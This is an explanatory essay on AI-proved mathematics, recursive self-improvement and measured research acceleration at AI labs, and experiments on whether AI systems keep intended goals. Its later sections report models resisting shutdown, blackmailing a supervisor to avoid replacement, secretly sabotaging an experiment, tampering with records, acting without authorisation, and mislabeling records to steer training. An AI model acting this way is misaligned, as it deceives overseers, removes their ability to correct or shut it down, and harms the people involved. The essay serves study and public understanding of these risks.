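Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is" (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). Jonathan Keating, at Oxford, had found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, but at first glance Alpöge's proof seemed to him to use "completely different ingredients". Early reviewers think one of its core ideas is to carry over to the whole numbers methods from the Weil conjectures, a set of statements about counting solutions to equations.

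Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. His complaint has some merit, since an author normally explains a proof, and Alpöge has left much of that work to others. But if Alpöge had kept quiet for a month while he tidied the code, other mathematicians would have kept working on a problem that he believed he had solved.

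By December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. It pays only after a proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

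Conrad had a personal reason to feel strongly, because his former student Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent almost 12 years on a proof of his own, without AI. The two had planned to work on it for about another year. A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft online. Conrad told The Washington Post that if they said nothing, people would come to believe that human creativity requires AI. This account comes from Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*.

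Conrad at first called the draft credible and without major gaps. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Page 522 of the draft also contains a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. The draft is therefore not yet a proof, and Masullo said it was not fit for submission. He may still succeed, and his method covers a wider family of functions than Alpöge's. But he has been displaced in a job that few people would have thought vulnerable, because he has lost the chance to be first and a year to correct his mistakes in private.

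### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Riemann proof was the latest of many such results. In July, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about polynomials. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smoothly flowing fluid always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents had proved that a fluid starting at rest can blow up if a suitable outside force pushes it.

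The Clay Institute allows such a force and said the problem had "apparently been settled". OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that OpenAI had written out its results fully in Lean. Even so, mathematicians were less confident in this proof than in the Riemann one, according to a BBC report that the Israeli newspaper Globes summarised in December.

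Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released results that he and Alpöge had found on related equations, using AI systems from both companies. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had used drafts that the pair had kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of the work before Buckmaster released it, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through training. Buckmaster also alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

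Lean can't settle this dispute because it only checks whether a proof is correct, not where its ideas came from. According to Conrad, Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might produce a proof from his ideas without crediting him. If other mathematicians start keeping their drafts private, AI will speed up mathematics less.

Alpöge and Buckmaster went further on 20 November, the day of the Riemann release, with a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up without any outside force. They had not yet published the numerical data that a key step depends on, so others could not check the whole argument.

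OpenAI made its largest release on 6 October, publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, including the quasi-Riemann proof. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release and reports that mathematicians call it "The Drop". OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

A year earlier, Bubeck had claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Marcus's *Erdosgate* pointed out that it had found existing solutions in the literature. That episode is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing an AI company's announcement. For the Riemann Hypothesis, outsiders had the evidence and could run it on their own computers.

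### Whether the skill carries over to other work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, called the Riemann Hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is not weapons-grade, though the same process might enrich it further. Bridson, who has no history of such warnings, also called mathematics a canary, according to Globes, and worried about whether AI systems will do what people intend.

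Understanding AI suggests that the skill may not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, so a model that proves the hardest theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

These two views are closer than they sound, because Yudkowsky's claim covers only what people can test. A model can practise on millions of theorems and learn at once which attempts failed, whereas a wedding planner gets one attempt per couple and may never hear what the guests disliked. The second species argument depends on machines surpassing people at strategy, persuasion and running large organisations, where tests are mostly slow and ambiguous. The proof makes it more likely that machines will overtake people wherever a quick and reliable test exists. That category is still large, and probably includes much of software and chip design. It also includes some ways of making money, such as trading, where results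 arrive every day.

Minsky's machine takes over the planet because it is extremely capable, has no goal except the proof, and can acquire any equipment it needs. Claude was capable enough for the mathematics, but people controlled everything around it. Alpöge steered the work, and he asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the result. More computing power does help with such problems, as the argument from instrumental goals assumes. AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing power, according to GeekWeek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?*, but people make those purchases.

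One project without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. If one in a hundred such projects ended badly, each would still have a 99 per cent chance of going well. The case does show that a system can solve the problem in the thought experiment without first taking over the world, so a hard goal does not by itself make a takeover necessary. To learn what a system would do with more freedom, we need cases in which a system had that freedom.

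### Whether it counts as human progress

Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician writing in The Observer, doubts that the proof is mathematics. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. The comparison works if the point of proving theorems is the work of finding the proof, but mathematicians also wanted to use the result. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that they had already proved hundreds of results that hold if the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Those results no longer depend on an assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

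That is progress, though less than it might appear, because almost everyone already believed the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal. The proof lacks what mathematicians call theory building. For example, nobody could subtract three from two until somebody invented negative numbers, and the invention was far more useful than the answer to that one sum. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thinks a proof that people understood could be "something like a Rosetta Stone" connecting different branches of mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians can now look for those connections in an argument they know to be correct, which they didn't have in October.

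They may also have less time and money for the search. Yates argues that producing proofs may no longer be what holds mathematics back. If so, understanding them becomes the slow part, and mathematicians' training becomes more valuable. But Hannah Fry asked in New Scientist how a university would justify paying for a mathematics department if AI can extend knowledge faster and more cheaply. The answer depends on whether funders want explanations or only theorems.

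Even if mathematics sped up greatly, the rest of science might not. Eve, the robot that searches for malaria drugs, must wait for the results of each round of experiments before revising its hypotheses, and better reasoning would not make a compound act faster. If experiments take four-fifths of a project's time and thinking takes the rest, instant thinking would shorten the project by only a fifth. If better hypotheses also halved the number of experiments, the project would take 40 per cent of its original time. So AI helps most in a laboratory by choosing better experiments, though confirming that it has chosen well takes more than a day.

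Easy checking could also influence which questions people ask. The hypothesis, the fluid equations and the Jacobian conjecture were all problems that people had already stated precisely, which is why a computer could help settle them. If such successes attract funding and prestige, researchers may neglect subjects where nobody has yet worked out the right question.

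## AI systems that do AI research

AI research suits machines for some of the same reasons as mathematics, since a researcher can often time a program or score a small model within hours. But AI research matters far more to the dispute. An AI system that helps build a better one could speed up every field the better one can work in, which is the progress Domingos hoped for. If the better system then does more of the next round of research, and does it better, the process can repeat. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, may leave people with machines that they didn't design and can't follow.

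### An explosion and a plateau

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote him often leave out.

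Good didn't show that the improvements would add up to much. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 1 per cent better, the next improvement is 0.1 per cent, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but they never become more than about 11 per cent better than the first.

Domingos replies that physical limits will force any such process to level off. He must be right eventually, because computers need energy, give off heat and can't send signals faster than light. However, those limits seem far above the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at roughly 100 metres a second. Chess engines may already be near a plateau, since nearly all top correspondence games are draws, but even the world champion would have no hope of beating one.

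If AI systems stopped improving at a level far above human ability, that would partly help Domingos's case, because people would have time to study them and safety tests would no longer go out of date with each release. But this would be of little help if people lost control before the systems reached that level. His case requires AI either to stop improving at a lower level or to improve slowly, and physics doesn't guarantee either.

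### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. The total time for *n* doublings is then 12(1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*) months, or 12*n* months if *r* is 1.

| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 5 doublings (32 times) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 doublings (about a million times) |
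|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long | 40 months | 54 months | 59 months |
| The same | 60 months | 120 months | 240 months |
| 1.2 times as long | 89 months | 312 months | 2,240 months |

In the first row, all possible doublings fit within 60 months, because 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60. In the last row, the twentieth doubling finishes after nearly 187 years.

The value of *r* depends on how much each doubling speeds up research and how much harder the next doubling is. Later doublings get harder because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. If research goes 1.5 times as fast but the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much work, *r* is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. If research goes only 1.25 times as fast and the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, *r* is 1.2. So progress can slow down even when an AI system helps a great deal with its own improvement.

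No real process could follow the first row to the end. The thirtieth doubling would take about 14 hours, and nobody can build a data centre or train a large model in that time. If no doubling can take less than a month, the limit starts to matter after the twelfth doubling, in month 56. Capability then doubles once a month without ever becoming infinite. But it is already about 4,000 times its starting level by then, so the limit doesn't make the result safe.

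Early evidence may not show which row applies. The second doubling takes 11.4 months if *r* is 0.95 and 12.6 months if it is 1.05. After two doublings the processes differ by only about five weeks, although the first runs away within 20 years and the second never does. This helps to explain why *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It also notes that almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

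### What the laboratories count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job.

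In another test, which is closer to research, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This is striking progress at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score, but Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training.

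Choosing the next step in research is harder to score. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the human's choice. It judged the model's better in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview.

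The human had chosen badly at these moments, so the comparison favours the model. At 127 other moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If one step in ten is a mistake, a researcher who always followed the model would improve about 24 per cent of steps (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.2). A sensible researcher would ask the model only when stuck.

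In September Anthropic announced measures of AI's role in its research, which it said it would publish regularly. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). That figure is for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the research, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who led each piece of work.

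The share can't keep rising at that rate, because two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent. It can also rise without people leading fewer projects. If a laboratory has 100 projects led by people and adds 35 small ones led by Claude that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude leads 26 per cent of the total. Anthropic reports work of this kind. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes for a long-neglected class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

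OpenAI uses a different milestone, an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached this goal. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and doesn't mean that the agents could replace three researchers. An agent can spend eight hours on a task that a person would have finished in a morning or judged not worth starting.

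The interns also need a lot of help. In the six months OpenAI examined, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that it had also acquired much more computing power.

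### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (recursive self-improvement) explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

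In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not believe AI was doubling the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Outsiders had reason to be wary of such judgements. METR (2026) had reviewed the company's February report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

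METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* adds that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. From all the evidence, METR estimated the speed-up at about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

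On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The August finding of no sustained doubling therefore held for about three months at most.

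Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The visible evidence also depends on three models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without those models, one could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

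Sceptics had already offered other explanations for that jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have used unusually large amounts of computing power for the model, in which case the faster progress could be temporary. It also suggests that the company may tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. METR's findings on training compute largely rebut the first explanation. The second is harder for outsiders to dismiss, because the published speed-up comes from Anthropic's index.

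### From twice the progress to ten times the work

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. Suppose each supplies one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still supplies one, better methods must supply three. Research into methods must then go three times as fast.

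That research also has two inputs, people's work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally, so the pace of research is proportional to the square root of each. To triple the pace with the same computing power, researchers must do nine (3²) times as much work. She gives a range of four to nine times for the start of the acceleration. Keeping up the faster pace takes ever more help as the easy ideas run out, so she estimates about ten times for today, though she calls this very uncertain.

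It matches what employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported, which was that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But the match depends on the square root, so it is less impressive than it looks. If people's work counted for only a third of the pace and experiments for two-thirds, tripling the pace would take 3³, or 27, times as much work.

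People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. As *Not So Fast* recounts, the programmers estimated that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating.

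In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported about four times the output with Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research said in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the company was very unlikely to be gaining as much as it would if all its staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi. METR's result was well above that forecast.

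Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. That would require each doubling to keep coming faster than the last, and METR compared only two periods. We would see the pace double early in a runaway acceleration, but also after a useful set of tools had spread through the company. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though its analysis of bottlenecks isn't public.

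A doubled pace also does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout the year, and METR ruled out only a faster increase. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which would require *r* in the table to be at least 1 if other resources stopped growing. Their conclusion could still be correct given METR's finding. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical that month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

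### What people still decide

At Anthropic, people still supply the goal, but in engineering they "no longer need to supply the method". This is almost exactly the arrangement Domingos described. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning.

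Kirgis and colleagues provided some independent evidence in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models, but the results suggest that judgement was a weakness. METR likewise concluded in November that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

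Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than researchers think. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between people mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude is good at. In one AI safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment and did far better than two human researchers, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

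Checking the work may be the more urgent difficulty. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much code. This follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. Part of Anthropic's response is to have Claude review the code too. When the company tested this on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Excellent engineers had missed those bugs, so the extra review is useful.

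But when Claude reviews code it wrote, it may overlook the same fault again. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because it was checked by Lean's kernel, which doesn't share Claude's weaknesses. Nobody has a comparable way to certify that a new model will behave well. An Anthropic employee who was still, at least formally, in charge of the work admitted that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

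Faster AI research would not speed up everything else to the same degree. In a keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI will amplify people's work and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly end it. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced their steam engines with electric ones. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory, and he expects organisations to need decades to adapt to AI as well. He makes an exception for a break with the past such as recursive self-improvement, although he isn't very worried about it. His argument supports Domingos on jobs more than on control, since a laboratory could lose track of its own systems long before other businesses had reorganised.

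### Asking everyone to slow down

In 2026, some of the people running this research asked for it to slow down. On 6 September, the day OpenAI made its announcement about research interns, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (Willison, 2026). Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026). Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, did not.

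These people know more than almost anyone about what the systems can do, so their alarm counts as evidence. They also have mixed motives. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Rules that bind every company may favor the companies already ahead. But a real slowdown would cost these companies money, and Nvidia, which sells them chips, had reason to object.

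None of them proposed to stop alone. Anthropic had explained in June that a pause by one company would change who is in the lead without giving the world much more time. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. But a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

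OpenAI's experience suggests that even a restriction inside one company may slow research less than it appears to. In August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers made up for about 85 per cent of the fall by moving computing power to other models. A pause meant to slow research as a whole would therefore have to limit the use of chips as well as work on the model that caused the worry.

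Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that the missing evidence could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is fair if the acceleration is dangerous, but the public must then trust METR's account of how dangerous it is.

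## Experiments on whether learners keep the goals they are given

An AI system that helps design its successor could pass on its faults as well as its skills, so it matters whether training gives a system the goal its makers intended. Domingos wrote in Scientific American that AI systems "have no will of their own" and that "the goals remain unchanged" as they get better at a task.

"Goal" can mean three things here. The objective is the score that training increases. The learned goal is what the trained system works towards, which people can only infer from its behaviour. The instruction is what a user tells the system to do on a particular occasion.

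Suppose a company trains an assistant to get high ratings from customers. Agreeing with customers usually earns a high rating, so the assistant learns to agree. A customer then asks for honest criticism of her business plan. If the assistant praises a bad plan, it follows its learned goal of agreeing and ignores her instruction. If she finds out and gives it a low rating, it has also failed at the objective the company trained it on.

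Domingos's second claim holds for the objective. The open question is whether the learned goal matches it.

### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

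The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran skilfully to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. They had rewarded it only for getting the coin, but it had learned something closer to "go right", which had always worked before and was apparently easier to learn.

The agent could still avoid pits, but it scored badly because it used its skills to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm.

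In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and scored only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one made sense. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. Collecting keys had been an instrumental goal and had become a goal in its own right.

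Sometimes the training objective doesn't determine which behaviour is correct. The team trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Engineers who wanted it to follow shape would call this a mistake, but the target in training had always been both yellow and a line.

Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun fault. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The original agent wasn't completely indifferent to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

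These experiments used small networks playing simple games, and the engineers knew exactly which two things had always occurred together in training. Nobody could list every such coincidence in the text and tasks used to train a language model.

### Interrupting a model halfway through its work

Because users give language models their goals in words, a model that misbehaves may have learned a bad goal or may be following a badly written instruction.

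Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

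Clearer instructions removed most of the resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when they told it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

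A team at Google DeepMind also told three leading models how to carry out the shutdown, and the resistance disappeared. It did not return when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. If the models had a strong drive to survive, that news should have made them resist more. The team did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown the most in the original experiment.

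The most likely explanation is that the models received two conflicting instructions and prioritised the maths. Thorstad adds that no harm was at stake, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the remaining problems came from one model. He is right that this is weak evidence that a machine would resist being shut down during a catastrophe.

The result still bears on the argument from instrumental goals, which doesn't require a model to value survival for its own sake, only to avoid shutdown so that it can finish its task. Users can prevent this with one clear sentence if they anticipate the conflict between finishing the task and allowing shutdown, but they won't foresee every conflict of this kind.

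### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave models a stronger temptation. In one scenario, a model read fictional company emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of any Claude model, at 96 per cent.

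Many versions of the test gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, so the blackmail could again be a way to complete an assigned task. Anthropic therefore also tried a version with no assigned goal, in which the replacement system had the same priorities as the model. Most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail, which is harder to attribute to conflicting instructions. But in their written reasoning, only some models treated self-preservation as important in itself, while others wrote that losing them would hurt the company, or questioned the supervisor's honesty.

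Researchers at the University of California have since studied models that protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported that they suggested three possible explanations: human loyalty copied from the training data, a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". These are all guesses, and the first is much the simplest.

### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

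In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many researchers thought that people would soon be able to converse with apes.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had shared this hope, recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange, which suggests that he kept signing until he got one. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his analysis.

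Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI work: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that credits models with human motives. They also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from propensity (what it tends to do without being asked). In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model "Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all costs" and then gave it a chance to disable human oversight. A model that accepts shows that it can behave ruthlessly when told to, which is not very surprising.

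Their criticism is fair, and the shutdown experiments show how to answer it. Researchers learned much more by varying the instructions than from the first high resistance rate. The critics also say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

A contrived scenario can be informative, but a model may behave differently if it classifies the scenario as a likely test. It may behave better because it treats the scenario as monitored, or worse because it treats it as fiction.

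### Sabotage, fraud and false labels in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in fictional workplaces, running each model 20 times in most scenarios. They searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, so their rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

In one scenario, a model works for an AI company that plans an experiment the model has objected to on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of these, it secretly altered the work while presenting the experiment as genuine. Kimi K2.6 did something similar once, and the other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Twenty runs per model is a small sample, since a model that sabotaged one run in seven would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no sabotage.

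Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

A second scenario shows that perfect obedience would not be safe either. The founder of a failing company asks an agent to help him hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In another run, GPT-5.5 first helped the founder, then disobeyed him and warned the investors. The tampering is the misuse by people that Domingos worried about. The warning was well meant, but no one had authorised it, and the agent might have been wrong about the founder.

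The best-controlled experiment tested AI judges, models that grade other models' behaviour. Developers use these grades in training. Lynch and colleagues showed judges 18 records in which Claude had refused an instruction, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. The judges only had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct answer was always "non-compliant".

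The researchers then changed what they told the judge about how its label would be used. When they said that a "non-compliant" label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of calls. When they said that a "compliant" label would discourage the behaviour it described, the error rate was 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent. The records and the correct answers were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

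A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 per cent, mainly because the model often declined to give a label. When the original definition was used with an explicit option to decline, most Claude judges usually declined, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7 per cent of calls.

Other companies' models made far fewer errors in the first version, about 1 to 14 per cent. However, the researchers had picked cases that Claude models tend to care about, and other models might fail on different cases.

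These judges seem to have acted on a value that Anthropic probably meant to teach, since most people would want a model to refuse to help with mass surveillance. They were not trying to survive or to finish a task. But Anthropic's published principles for Claude tell it not to influence training without permission, so the company had not asked the judges to defend the value this way. A false label looks exactly like a true one, and the researchers caught these only because they already knew the right answers.

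### Training the blackmail away

Developers can correct some of these faults, which is evidence for Domingos's view that people stay in charge. In the full paper on Anthropic's attempt to stop the blackmail, also called *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that gaps in safety training were the main cause. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model using tools by itself. When placed in a dramatic office scenario, the model reverted to what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction.

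Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. This is some evidence that Hollywood's portrayals of AI, which Domingos complained mislead people, may also have influenced the model's behavior.

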